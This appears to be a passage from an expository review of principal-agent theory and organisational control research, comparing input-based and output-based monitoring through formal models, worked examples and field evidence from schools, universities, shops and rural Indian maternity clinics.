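Suppose an orchard owner hires pickers for a week, and working e hours costs any picker the equivalent of e² pounds. An ordinary picker harvests fruit worth £20 an hour and an expert £40 an hour, but the owner cannot tell them apart. The best week for an ordinary picker has 10 hours, which produce £200 of fruit and cost the picker £100 in effort. If the owner keeps the fruit, she pays ordinary pickers £100. If the pickers keep it, she can charge them £100 for access to the trees. An expert who takes the contract meant for ordinary pickers gains:

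| | Owner keeps the fruit | Picker keeps the fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner checks hours | £0 | £200 |
| Owner weighs the fruit | £75 | £75 |

When the owner checks hours and keeps the fruit, an expert gains nothing by posing as an ordinary picker, because 10 hours of work tire experts as much as anyone else. When she weighs the fruit instead, an expert posing as an ordinary picker can pick £200 worth in 5 hours, at an effort cost of only £25. When pickers keep the fruit and the owner checks hours, the expert harvests £400 worth in 10 hours and is left with £200 after subtracting the fee and the cost of effort. To make experts choose the contract meant for them, the owner must offer them at least as much as they would gain by posing as ordinary pickers. Economists call this payment an information rent.

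Khalil and Lawarrée (1995), in *Input Versus Output Monitoring*, established this pattern in a general model. A principal does better to monitor inputs if she keeps the output, and to monitor output if the agent keeps it. If she can choose both what to monitor and who keeps the output, she will monitor inputs and keep the output. Maskin and Riley (1985), in *Input Versus Output Incentive Schemes*, had already compared the two kinds of monitoring for agents who are residual claimants and found output monitoring better. Goodhue (1998), in *Input Control and Common Risk*, explains that able agents work harder when the scheme does not distort what they earn from extra effort. She also notes that Khalil and Lawarrée's comparison assumes equal monitoring costs. The orchard owner would rather weigh the fruit if tracking hours cost her more than the rent it saved.

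The owner can do better if she decides afterwards what to check. An expert who works only 5 hours has the right amount of fruit but too few hours, while one who works 10 hours has too much fruit. To match both figures, the expert would have to work the full 10 hours and throw half the fruit away, and so would gain nothing. *Catching the agent on the wrong foot* (Khalil and Lawarrée, 2001) shows that a principal benefits from keeping this choice open, and can even reach the first-best result when the agent's information advantage is small.

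Goodhue uses information rents to explain why American poultry processors supply farmers with chicks and feed instead of letting them buy their own. An able farmer who posed as a less able one would normally choose the cheapest mix of feed and effort. The processor prevents this by fixing the amount of feed, and so pays a smaller rent. It gives less able farmers more feed, relative to effort, than would minimise production costs, because the saving in rent outweighs the extra production cost. Her model assumes that processor and farmer know equally well how to raise chickens. She notes that where the farmer knows more, the principal may prefer to let him choose the inputs.

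A conservation regulator may lack information about both farmers' costs and the best way to produce environmental results. In White and Hanley's model, a regulator who knows each farm's costs gets the same conservation at the same price from input and output contracts. When she cannot see how productive the land is, and so how much profit a farmer gives up by setting it aside, input contracts leave farmers a smaller information rent than output contracts do. White and Hanley also note that output pay encourages farmers to use their knowledge of how to produce the environmental result, which may be better than the regulator's. Their model leaves out this advantage because it assumes that the regulator knows how land and effort turn into conservation.

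## What happens to the work that no measure captures

Most of the models so far assume that the output measure covers everything the principal wants from the agent, even if noisily. A school has no such measure, because it can test whether pupils can multiply but not whether they have become more curious. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect creative thinking, writing and speaking in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989, one geography teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

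The supporters treated teaching as a single kind of effort, as the linear model does, so they expected a stronger incentive to bring more of it. The critics thought teaching involved two kinds of effort that compete for the same hours.

### Two tasks and one measure

Holmström and Milgrom's model keeps linear pay and normally distributed noise but lets the agent divide effort between tasks. Suppose a teacher puts effort t1 into basic skills and t2 into reasoning. A test measures t1 with a noise variance of s1², and nothing measures t2. If the teacher does some of both, the best piece rate on the test score is:

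b = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the value to the school of one more unit of effort on each task. C11 and C22 measure how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, like c in the linear model. C12 measures how much an extra unit of one task adds to the burden of the next unit of the other, and it is positive when the tasks compete for the teacher's time or energy. As before, r is risk aversion.

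The numerator follows from how the teacher reacts. Nobody pays for teaching reasoning, so the teacher does it only until another unit would be a burden. An extra unit of work on basic skills raises the marginal cost of teaching reasoning by C12, so the teacher does C12/C22 fewer units of it. The school gains B1 from the extra work on basic skills and loses B2·C12/C22 from the reduced work on reasoning. The denominator adjusts for risk. If C12 is zero and B1 is 1, the formula reduces to the linear model's, 1/(1 + rcs²).

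Suppose B1, B2, C11 and C22 all equal 1, C12 is 0.5, and the teacher is risk-neutral (r = 0). Each extra unit of basic skills then displaces half a unit of reasoning, and the best piece rate is 0.5, compared with 1 for a risk-neutral agent in the linear model. If reasoning is worth 3 per unit instead of 1, the school loses 1.5 in reasoning for every 1 it gains in basic skills. The best piece rate is then −0.5, so the school should reduce the teacher's pay as test scores rise.

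The table shows what the teacher does at each piece rate, assuming that a teacher on a flat salary puts one unit of effort into each task.

| Piece rate | Effort on basic skills | Effort on reasoning | Change in surplus if reasoning is worth 1 | Change in surplus if reasoning is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | −0.50 | +0.17 |
| 0 (flat salary) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | +0.17 | −0.50 |
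| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.33 |

At a piece rate of 1, the teacher more than doubles the work on basic skills, but the surplus is no higher than under a flat salary, even when the two tasks are equally valuable.

These numbers assume that the teacher is risk-neutral. If the teacher were risk-averse, with r = 2 and a noise variance of 0.5, the best rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.29. Risk aversion moves the rate towards zero but cannot change its sign. Even a perfectly accurate test would not remove the problem. The school also cannot make the teacher the residual claimant, because Holmström and Milgrom point out that this solution fails when the principal's benefit is too poorly observed to hand over.

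A negative piece rate is rarely practical. A teacher whose pay fell as test scores rose could tell pupils to leave some questions blank, which takes no effort and doesn't help them learn to reason. The school would then do best with a rate of zero. A flat salary can therefore be the best contract even when one of the teacher's tasks is valuable and perfectly measured.

The conclusion reverses if C12 is negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. Pupils who know their multiplication tables, for example, may be easier to teach to reason. With C12 at −0.5 and both tasks worth 1, the best piece rate is 1.5, more than the basic skills are worth by themselves. The two sides of the dispute over teachers' pay therefore need to establish whether the tasks compete for the teacher's time and how much the untested one is worth, neither of which they can learn from evidence that teachers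 respond to bonuses.

### The case for a fixed wage

Holmström and Milgrom get their strongest result by assuming that an hour of work is equally tiring whatever the task, and that the worker is content to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay. Their example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

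On a fixed wage, such a builder does not mind how those hours are divided, so the owner can ask for the mix she wants. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than one spent on detail, and the builder moves every hour to speed. If a careless renovation is worthless, the best contract has no bonus, even for a risk-neutral builder.

Home renovation contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include them. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buildings being more standardised, which lets buyers specify and check quality. Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners often change the design midway, which would cancel any clause about timing.

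The same reasoning helps explain employment without relying on risk aversion alone. Suppose the unmeasured task is looking after an asset, such as a shop's reputation. An employee who earns commission will neglect the shop because somebody else owns it. A franchisee who owns it is tempted to spend too much time on upkeep, and so needs a strong incentive to sell. According to Holmström and Milgrom, fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay. Franchising and strong incentives can therefore occur together for reasons unrelated to how risky the outlet is.

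They also cite studies of the electronic components industry by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. Companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, when they found an individual's sales hard to measure. This difficulty was the best predictor of the choice. The finding fits the multitask model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies want to supervise what they cannot measure.

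A fixed wage may not remove the incentives attached to a measure. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that good test scores can lead to later pay rises or affect which classes a teacher gets. Teachers may then teach to the test even without a bonus. A school that wants weak incentives has to limit these uses of the scores too.

### Changing the job instead of the pay

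A principal can also encourage unmeasured work by removing whatever competes with it. Holmström and Milgrom use this idea to explain why some employees are allowed to run personal errands during office hours and others are not. In a hypothetical example, an hour of the main job is worth £40 to the employer. Spending t hours a week on a side activity is worth 60t − 5t² pounds to the employee, and each of those hours is taken from the main job.

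On a fixed wage, the employee spends six hours on the side activity, stopping when another hour would be worth nothing. Those hours are worth £180 to the employee and cost the employer £240. A ban makes sense, because the employer could raise the salary by £180 and still be £60 better off. With a commission of £30 per hour of the main job, the employee stops after three hours, which are worth £135 to the employee and displace £120 of work. The employer should now allow the activity, because its value to the employee exceeds the value of the displaced work once the commission is above £20 per hour.

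Freedom and strong incentives should therefore go together. Holmström and Milgrom saw the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure, and in 1991 they predicted that working from home would come with more performance pay. In their model, the employer should ban the activities that take up too much time, even if they are the ones the employee values most.

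A principal can also give the tasks to different people. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a principal divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement gives one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other worker the rest, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. The workers share no tasks, because if both were paid on the same measure, its noise would affect both workers' pay. A school, for example, could have one teacher for basic skills and another for reasoning.

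Many jobs are hard to divide this way. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care over the same item, and Holmström and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates the principal's freedom to group tasks. Corts (2007) discusses workers who each handle both selling and customer care. Paying each worker for personal sales keeps the number of noisy measures small, but it leaves the firm no way to change how the worker divides effort between the two tasks.

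The principal may instead look for an agent who cares about the unmeasured task. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau 2026) argues that firms do best with managers who care more about poorly measured goals than the firm itself does. The firm can then safely attach strong incentives to the well-measured goals. In the earlier example, a teacher who personally valued each unit of reasoning at 1 would respond to a piece rate of 1 by supplying 1.67 units of effort on each task, which is what the school would choose if it could observe effort on both. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for companies with social goals, and infers that such a company can offer strong profit incentives and still be sincere about those goals. Both results are theoretical, and they require the firm to recognise such managers when it hires them.

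Many employers add personal judgement to their pay formulas. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's judgement of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability (Gibbons, 2001, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*). No court can enforce such a bonus, so workers have to believe that the employer values its reputation enough to pay it. *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) describes an intermediate arrangement, in which the measures are formal but managers use their judgement to decide how much each one counts.

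Car dealerships combine several of these methods. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2006) found in *Performance Measure Properties* that dealerships put most weight on the measures with the least noise, distortion and scope for manipulation. The dealerships also used additional bonuses, and rewards such as promotion or greater autonomy, to balance managers' tasks. Because the dealership decides on promotions afterwards, it can withhold one from a manager who has manipulated the figures.

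### How much a distorted measure can achieve

Baker's work gives distortion a size. Let a1 and a2 be the agent's efforts on two tasks, each with its own cost of a²/2, so that the tasks do not compete. The principal's payoff and the performance measure depend on them as follows, leaving out noise:

value = f1·a1 + f2·a2

measure = g1·a1 + g2·a2

A risk-neutral agent with piece rate b chooses efforts b·g1 and b·g2. The measure thus fixes the proportions of the two efforts, and the piece rate only scales them up or down. The surplus is b(f1g1 + f2g2) − b²(g1² + g2²)/2, which is largest at:

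b = (f1g1 + f2g2) / (g1² + g2²)

If f and g are drawn as arrows from the same point, they form an angle θ. At the best piece rate, the surplus is cos²θ times the surplus the principal could achieve if she could specify both efforts. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) derives this share from Baker's use of the angle. Multiplying the measure by a constant changes the best piece rate but not the angle, so the share stays the same.

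Suppose both tasks matter equally, so f = (1, 1), but the measure records only the first, so g = (1, 0). The angle θ between them is 45 degrees, and cos²θ is 0.5. With the best piece rate, which is 1, the agent supplies one unit of the first task and none of the second, for a surplus of 0.5. The ideal is one unit of each, for a surplus of 1.

With f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), only the first task is valuable, but the measure rewards both. For example, practising exam tricks might raise a test score as much as real teaching does. The angle is again 45 degrees, so half the ideal surplus cannot be achieved, but the best piece rate falls to 0.5 because half the effort it induces is wasted.

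The two tasks can also be the same work in different circumstances. Autor retells an example of Baker's with two equally likely situations. A unit of effort adds 10 to the principal's payoff and 5 to the measure in the first, and 5 to the payoff and 10 to the measure in the second. Only the agent knows which situation applies, and paying on the measure leads him to work harder in the second, where his effort is worth less to the principal. The best piece rate is still positive, at 0.8, because the principal wants some effort in both situations. In Baker's terms, f = (10, 5) and g = (5, 10), so the agent delivers 64% of the ideal surplus.

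Autor shows that a principal who can also observe effort should pay one rate for what that effort would normally add to the measure and another for any difference between the measure and that expected amount. In this example, the second rate is −1 because an unexpectedly high figure means that the agent worked when work was worth less. Together, the two rates lead the agent to choose the ideal effort in both situations. When the measure is only loosely related to value, the contract improves on a single piece rate but falls short of the ideal.

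Gibbons explains that a measure can move closely with the principal's payoff and still be a poor basis for pay, because "alignment is more important than noise." A division's accounting earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle, yet a manager paid on earnings has no reason to invest for the long run.

### Why paying for steps distorts too

A list of inputs can be as distorted as any output measure, even though input measures are often attractive because they contain little noise. If good care consists of n equally valuable steps and the principal pays for k of them, cos²θ equals k/n. A checklist that covers eight of ten steps can therefore deliver at most 80% of the ideal surplus, however accurately an inspector records those eight.

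When the agent is risk-averse, noise reduces the share further. The share becomes:

cos²θ × (g1² + g2²) / (g1² + g2² + rs²)

A principal might choose between paying for an input, which records one of two equally valuable tasks without noise, and paying for an output, which measures both tasks with noise. Paying for the input delivers 50% of the ideal surplus. If r is 2, paying for the output delivers 67% when the noise variance is 0.5, 50% when it is 1 and 33% when it is 2, so the principal should pay for the input only when the variance is above 1. In the linear model, paying for the input is better at any level of noise in the output, because the input is assumed to cover all the work. Kaarbøe and Olsen report that Baker used distortion to interpret the choice between input pay and output pay, and to explain why precise measures may receive little weight.

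The cos² rule assumes that the tasks do not compete for time, and this often makes paying for steps look better than it is. Budde shows that the rule fails as stated when one task affects the cost of another, and he provides a corrected version. Applied to the teacher whose test covers one of two equally valuable tasks, it gives these shares of the greatest possible gain over a flat salary:

| How the tasks interact | C12 | Share of the ideal gain |
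|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 25% |
| They are independent | 0 | 50% |
| They support each other | −0.5 | 75% |

When paid and unpaid tasks compete for a teacher's time, the measure delivers less because the teacher takes time from the unpaid task to do the paid one. The same happens on a ward or in a clinic where staff have only so many minutes per patient. A nurse who records every item on a checklist may use time that would have gone to explaining the treatment.

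### Evidence from schools and universities

*Multitasking, Dynamic Complementarities, and Incentives* (Fryer and Holden, 2013) reports an experiment in Houston, Texas, that tested the effects of paying for specific steps. In 2010–11, half of fifty low-performing schools were randomly chosen to offer payments. Fifth-graders in these schools earned $2 for each mathematics objective they mastered in a practice program by answering at least four of five test questions correctly. Their parents also received $2 per objective, plus $20 for each meeting with a teacher. Mathematics teachers received $6 per meeting and could earn bonuses for pupils' achievement. The other schools had the same software but no such payments for objectives or meetings. The scheme paid out about $875,000.

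The paid pupils mastered 125% more objectives than pupils in the comparison schools. When Fryer and Holden raised the price without warning, pupils went from mastering about 2 objectives a week at $2 each to 3.5 at $4 and 5.8 at $6.

On the state examinations, however, scores in mathematics, the paid subject, rose by only 0.081 standard deviations, while scores in reading, which was unpaid, fell by a similar amount, 0.077. A second standardised test showed no detectable gain in mathematics and a fall of 0.104 standard deviations in reading.

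The objectives were also a distorted measure of mathematics. Only 105 of the program's 152 objectives matched any state standard, and 91 of those belonged to three of the examination's six sections. Scores on those three sections rose by 0.137 standard deviations, while scores on the other three did not change significantly. Mastering an objective was an input to performance on the examination, and the objectives covered only part of what it tested.

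The average combines very different results for high-scoring and low-scoring pupils. Those in the top fifth on earlier tests gained 0.228 standard deviations in mathematics and lost nothing in reading. Those in the bottom fifth also mastered more objectives, but their mathematics scores did not improve and their reading scores fell by 0.165. Two years after the payments ended, the top group was still ahead in mathematics and the bottom group was 0.219 behind in reading.

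A survey found no change in pupils' enjoyment of the work, which makes it less likely that the money spoiled their interest. Parents in the paid schools were 12 percentage points more likely to ask more about mathematics than about reading, which fits a shift of attention towards mathematics. Because the scheme paid pupils, parents and teachers together, it is unclear whose attention mattered most. Less time spent on reading would not by itself explain why the loss lasted. Fryer and Holden suggest that early gaps in reading made later reading harder, or that weaker pupils learned from their extra effort that they were less able than they had thought, and then tried less.

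Evidence from more complex work comes from German universities, where a reform replaced professors' age-related pay with a basic salary and performance bonuses. *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation* (Ytsma, 2022) compared academics who got their first tenured post just before and just after the change. The new system raised the quantity of research by 14 to 18% and lowered the average quality of publications by 9 to 10%.

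Average quality can fall without anyone neglecting good work, as when a professor adds a weak paper to the usual strong ones. Much of the extra output came from less productive academics, who did not produce high-quality work anyway. The clearer sign of diversion comes from academics in the middle of the ability range, who wrote no more papers than before but fewer good ones. Academics responded to the prospect of negotiating better pay in a future job offer, and explicit performance bonuses in their current jobs added nothing to the response. Kaarbøe and Olsen's warning about incentives outside the formal contract seems to apply here.

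Stronger incentives do less damage when workers have little other work to neglect. Gibbons gives the example of a company that installs car windscreens, where Edward Lazear found that output rose after the company switched from salaries to piece rates. Fryer and Holden put the increase in productivity at 44% and attribute about half of it to the incentive alone. Gibbons cautions that few jobs are so narrow and so easy to monitor.

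At least one field experiment found that pay improved the quality of less routine work. Michael Gibbs, Susanne Neckermann and Christoph Siemroth, whose research Ytsma cites, found that rewarding employees for ideas to improve products and processes raised the quality of the ideas they submitted. Employees showed no sign of trading quality for quantity, but they could still have spent less time on their ordinary work.

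## Behavior-based and outcome-based control in organization research

Management scholars studied the same choice in the 1970s and 1980s, but they began with what a supervisor can measure. They call input-based arrangements behavior control and output-based ones outcome control. "Control" includes supervision, evaluation and promotion as well as pay.

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, describes a puzzling difference in staffing between purchasing and warehousing in the parts division of a large company. The purchasing department had only 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses needed about 1,400 people, 150 of them managers, to store and ship the items. Purchasers could ask a few manufacturers for prices and choose an offer without studying how anyone made the part.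 A warehouse foreman had no market price for a correctly packed order, so he watched the workers, checked their daily output and corrected them.

### Ouchi's table

Ouchi classifies work by whether the organisation knows how it produces results and whether it can measure those results.

| | Knows how work produces results | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Can measure results | Behaviour or outcome control (Apollo moon programme) | Outcome control (fashion boutique) |
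| Cannot measure results | Behaviour control (tin-can plant) | Selection and shared values (research laboratory) |

In the tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Cans are easy to count, so measuring results is possible here but unnecessary. In the boutique, nobody can write rules that would make a buyer of fashionable dresses successful, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins, stock turnover and markdowns on leftover dresses.

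The Apollo engineers could specify every step of a moon landing and could also measure the result unambiguously, since the capsule either came back or did not. When both kinds of control are possible, Ouchi advises choosing the cheaper one. One failure would have cost far too much, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step. A supervisor who watches the steps may be able to stop a mistake before it does damage, whereas an outcome measure records it only afterward. The linear model leaves out this reason for monitoring behavior.

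A company's research laboratory cannot rely on behavior-based or outcome-based control, because its managers cannot say which actions lead to a discovery and may need to wait ten, twenty or even fifty years to learn what one is worth. Ouchi argues that such organisations rely on "clan control". They hire people whose long training has taught them to share the organisation's values, and encourage rituals that express those values, such as attending professional meetings and publishing in journals. This takes time and works badly when staff turnover is high. But Ouchi warns that measuring ambiguous work anyway is likely to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". Holmström and Milgrom made a similar argument twelve years later. Chaigneau's firms also use selection, hiring managers who care about poorly measured goals, but they combine it with strong incentives.

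### Eisenhardt's propositions

Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, combined Ouchi's table with principal-agent theory, which management scholars usually call agency theory. She used the term task programmability for the organisation's knowledge of how work produces results. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, defined it as the degree to which someone can specify the agent's appropriate behaviour in advance. A shop cashier's job is highly programmable and a technology entrepreneur's is not. The 1989 review contains eight propositions about which contract suits which conditions:

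| Condition | Contract it favours | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better information about behaviour | Behaviour-based | The principal can pay for the work itself and spare the agent the risk |
| More uncertain outcomes | Behaviour-based | Outcome pay carries a larger risk premium |
| More risk-averse agent | Behaviour-based | The agent demands more for bearing the same risk |
| More risk-averse principal | Outcome-based | The principal gains more by passing risk to the agent |
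| More conflict between their goals | Outcome-based | An agent who shares the principal's goals needs no incentive |
| More programmable task | Behaviour-based | The principal can observe and evaluate the work more easily |
| More measurable outcomes | Outcome-based | Slow, joint or intangible results are hard to pay for |
| Longer relationship | Behaviour-based | The principal learns to assess the agent's behaviour |

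The propositions about uncertain outcomes and risk-averse agents match the linear model, but that model assumed a risk-neutral principal. If the principal has risk aversion R, the best incentive strength becomes:

b = (1 + Rcs²) / (1 + (r + R)cs²)

With c = 1, r = 2 and a noise variance of 0.5, as before, b rises from 0.5 when the principal is risk-neutral to 0.67 when she is as risk-averse as the agent. A small new company might therefore prefer to buy a component from a supplier at a fixed price rather than make it and bear the risk itself.

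In a 1984 study, Gordon Walker and David Weber found that uncertainty about technology and demand did not affect whether a large car manufacturer made or bought its components. Eisenhardt suggests that this was because the managers, who acted as the principal, were risk-neutral, since no single component mattered much to the company. In the formula, however, noise affects b unless the supplier is risk-neutral too.

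### Salaries and commissions in 54 shops

For her 1985 study, Eisenhardt approached all 95 specialty shops in a suburban shopping centre in the San Francisco Bay Area and got usable answers from 54. They sold goods such as clothes, cameras, toys and cheese, and averaged about eight employees. Store managers filled in a questionnaire, and in most shops one or two salespeople did too. In 33 shops, salespeople earned a salary or an hourly wage. In the other 21, at least 30% of their pay came from commission or a similar reward for their own sales.

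She tested four predictions. Larger F statistics mean that a factor contributed more to predicting how a shop paid.

| What should favour a salary | How she measured it | F |
|---|---|---|
| More programmable selling | Less service, less effort by customers in choosing, shorter sales and shorter training | 27.8 |
| Closer supervision | Less floor space, fewer employees and fewer salespeople per supervisor | 6.1 |
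| Costlier outcome measurement | Smaller chain, private or family ownership | 4.7 |
| More uncertain outcomes | More local competitors and higher failure rates in that line of business | 3.6 |

All four factors worked in the predicted direction, although uncertainty was significant only at the 10% level. Together they explained 49% of the variation and classified 45 of the 54 shops (83%) correctly, compared with 61% for guessing "salary" for every shop. The share of men on the staff and the price of a typical purchase, which an earlier study had linked to the level of salespeople's pay, added almost no explanatory power.

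The 83% overstates how well the model would predict pay elsewhere, because Eisenhardt fitted it to the same shops that it classified. The programmability result could also be explained by how little a salesperson's effort changes sales where customers serve themselves. A commission would then achieve little even if the manager could see none of the work. In the linear model, this corresponds to a lower v, the output per unit of effort.

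Behaviour-based pay is also a very broad category. Eisenhardt counts every salary or hourly wage as behaviour-based, and she found in her interviews that managers judged salespeople by watching them and used almost no formal measures of behaviour. The study provides no way to distinguish salaries that may have depended on what the manager saw, for example through the threat of dismissal, from salaries that may have been closer to Holmström and Milgrom's fixed wage, which depends on no measure at all.

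A laboratory experiment by Edward Conlon and Judi Parks avoided some of these problems by varying whether the principal could monitor the agent. Eisenhardt reports that pay depended less on performance when the principal could monitor the agent. Tradition also affected pay, both in the experiment and in her later study of retail sales, so employers may sometimes use a form of pay because it is customary.

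### Programmability and the agent's knowledge

Eisenhardt's prediction about programmability resembles Prendergast's explanation of delegation. In both, a principal who cannot specify the right actions should pay for results. Ouchi's boutique owner, who does not know what makes a good buyer, is in much the same position as Prendergast's construction company in Armenia.

However, Eisenhardt bases her prediction mainly on how easily principals can observe agents' behaviour. When a job is programmed, principals can more easily see whether the agent is doing it properly, so they can pay for behaviour. When it is less programmed, they can either pay for outcomes or invest in information systems, such as budgets, reports and extra layers of management. In Prendergast's and Nanba's models, better observation does not solve the problem, because the principal still doesn't know which task is best.

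The two accounts therefore make different predictions about what happens when monitoring becomes cheaper. A night guard's rounds are easy to specify but hard to see, so a sensor on each door lets the employer pay for completed rounds. A boutique owner who recorded all of a buyer's calls and visits to suppliers could tell whether the buyer was lazy, but not whether the buyer had picked the right dresses. Eisenhardt's argument suggests that cheaper monitoring should move both jobs towards behaviour-based pay. The economists' argument suggests that the buyer should still receive some pay for results, unless the owner also learns to judge the buyer's choices.

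The two arguments also differ in what the agent must know. A task is unprogrammable if nobody, including the agent, can specify the right behaviour in advance. In Ouchi's laboratory, for example, the scientists may be as unsure as their managers about which project will succeed. Prendergast's argument requires the agent to know more than the principal. If the buyer knows no better than the owner which dresses will sell, output pay may encourage the buyer to work harder or research fashion more, but it cannot draw on knowledge the buyer doesn't have.

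Like Prendergast's model, Eisenhardt's propositions help explain the mixed results of tests of the linear model, since uncertain outcomes and unprogrammable work often occur together but favour opposite kinds of pay. Her data from shops roughly separate the two effects, and programmability mattered much more than uncertainty. Programmability still had an effect when she controlled for supervision, which gives some, though weak, support to the economists' explanation, because floor space and staff numbers are crude measures of how much a manager sees. Her measures of programmability also fit both explanations. Longer training, for example, could mean that salespeople know more than their manager or that their work is harder to evaluate.

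### Sales forces and the link to performance

In 1987, Erin Anderson and Richard Oliver applied the distinction to how companies monitor, direct, evaluate and pay salespeople. In a pure outcome system, sales revenue is a sufficient measure of how well someone sells. In a behaviour system, the company monitors inputs and closely follows the sales process. Avila and Tadepalli (1999) explain that behaviour systems let companies balance immediate results against long-term relationships with customers. Salespeople under outcome control are more likely to avoid slow strategies with uncertain results, because they could lose their jobs before these strategies succeed.

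Oliver and Anderson (1994), in *An Empirical Test of the Consequences of Behavior- and Outcome-Based Sales Control Systems*, found that salespeople's perceptions of the control system affected both their feelings and their thinking. Cravens and colleagues (1993), in *Behavior-Based and Outcome-Based Salesforce Control-Systems*, examined 144 sales organisations and found support for predictions about behaviour-based control. *An empirical investigation of the antecedents of salesforce control systems* used data from 270 German sales organisations to test 11 hypotheses from agency theory, transaction-cost economics and Ouchi's work. The data supported many of the hypotheses, but larger sales forces used less behaviour control, contrary to prediction. Eisenhardt similarly found that larger shops relied more on commission, which she attributed partly to the difficulty of supervising many people.

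Much of this research asks people to describe the control system they work under, and their answers depend on their position. *An Empirical Investigation of Perceptual Incongruence Between Sales Managers and Salespeople* found that managers and salespeople in three Canadian high-technology industries described the control system differently. A company might therefore count as behaviour-based in a survey of its managers and outcome-based in a survey of its salespeople.

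*Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes* (Sihag and Rijsdijk, 2018) combined 120 samples from 108 studies of sales, software development and other work. After correction for unreliable measures, the average correlation with performance was 0.24 for outcome control, 0.26 for behaviour control and 0.32 for clan control. Correlations of this size account for about 6% to 10% of the variation in performance.

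The type of task made a significant difference only for behaviour control. The correlation between behaviour control and performance was 0.29 in sales but 0.11 in new product development, where the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. This roughly fits Ouchi's table, since managers rarely know which steps lead to a successful new product. But the correlation was 0.30 in software development, which is also hard to program in Eisenhardt's sense.

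Researchers also disagree about whether one kind of control replaces another. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that behaviour control and output control were not substitutes. Eisenhardt disagreed because the small chains in her study, for which commissions were expensive to administer, supervised their salespeople more closely. However, she used shop size to measure supervision, so this result may only show that small chains have small shops.

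Sihag and Rijsdijk's calculation does not establish their conclusion that each kind of control makes the others more effective, which goes further than Ouchi and Maguire. For outcome control, they start with a direct effect of 0.10 and add its correlations with the other two controls, each multiplied by that control's own effect, for a total of 0.234. Apart from rounding and a small adjustment for firm size, this total is the simple correlation between outcome control and performance. It will exceed the direct effect whenever organisations tend to use the controls together and the other controls are associated with better performance, even if no control strengthens another. A proper test would measure whether outcome control helps more where behaviour control is also strong, but few of the original studies reported this.

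Most studies measured performance through self-reports. Of the samples on outcome control that Sihag and Rijsdijk could classify, 82 used self-reported performance and 7 used archival records. The average correlation between outcome control and performance was 0.25 with self-reports and 0.14 with archival records. The difference was not statistically significant, but seven samples are too few to show that self-reports are unbiased.

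Even with accurate measures, it would be uncertain whether control improves performance or performance affects control. One survey item for clan control is whether the team had a strong community feeling, which success can create. Sihag and Rijsdijk found similar correlations in studies that followed organisations over time, which makes reverse causation less likely. But good management could also explain the correlations, since a well-run company may both perform better and use more of every kind of control.

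Studies of which contract companies choose have a different weakness, because they assume that companies pick the most efficient one. Eisenhardt acknowledges that they do not test efficiency directly. The shops she studied may have paid commissions where these worked best, or copied their competitors. To find out whether a shop would sell more under the other system, researchers would have to change how some shops pay, preferably at random, as field experiments in other settings have done.

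## Field experiments that paid for inputs and for outputs

Between 2012 and 2014, Mohanan and colleagues ran such an experiment among people who deliver babies in small private clinics in rural Karnataka, a state in southern India. They randomly assigned providers to one of three contracts. The first paid them for following medical guidelines, the second paid them for healthier mothers and babies, and the third included no performance pay.

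### Two contracts for maternity care

Of the 140 providers who signed, 135 stayed in the study: 38 with input contracts, 53 with output contracts and 44 in the comparison group. Nearly 60% had advanced training in obstetrics or a related field. Providers in all three groups received the same guidelines from the World Health Organization and the Indian government, so they could all look up what good care required.

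The input contract covered pregnancy care, childbirth care, newborn care, and advice to mothers after the birth about their own health and the baby's. A provider's score in each area was the average share of recommended steps that patients had received. For childbirth, the contract paid 750 rupees for each percentage point a provider scored above 65%, the estimated average before the trial.

The output contract paid providers for low rates of postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), pre-eclampsia (a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure) and sepsis. It also paid 15,000 rupees if none of the provider's newborn patients died. For haemorrhage, pay started once the rate fell below 35% and rose by 850 rupees for each further percentage point. Either contract could pay up to about 150,000 rupees, slightly more than 15% of a specialist doctor's salary, and neither could cost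 the provider anything.

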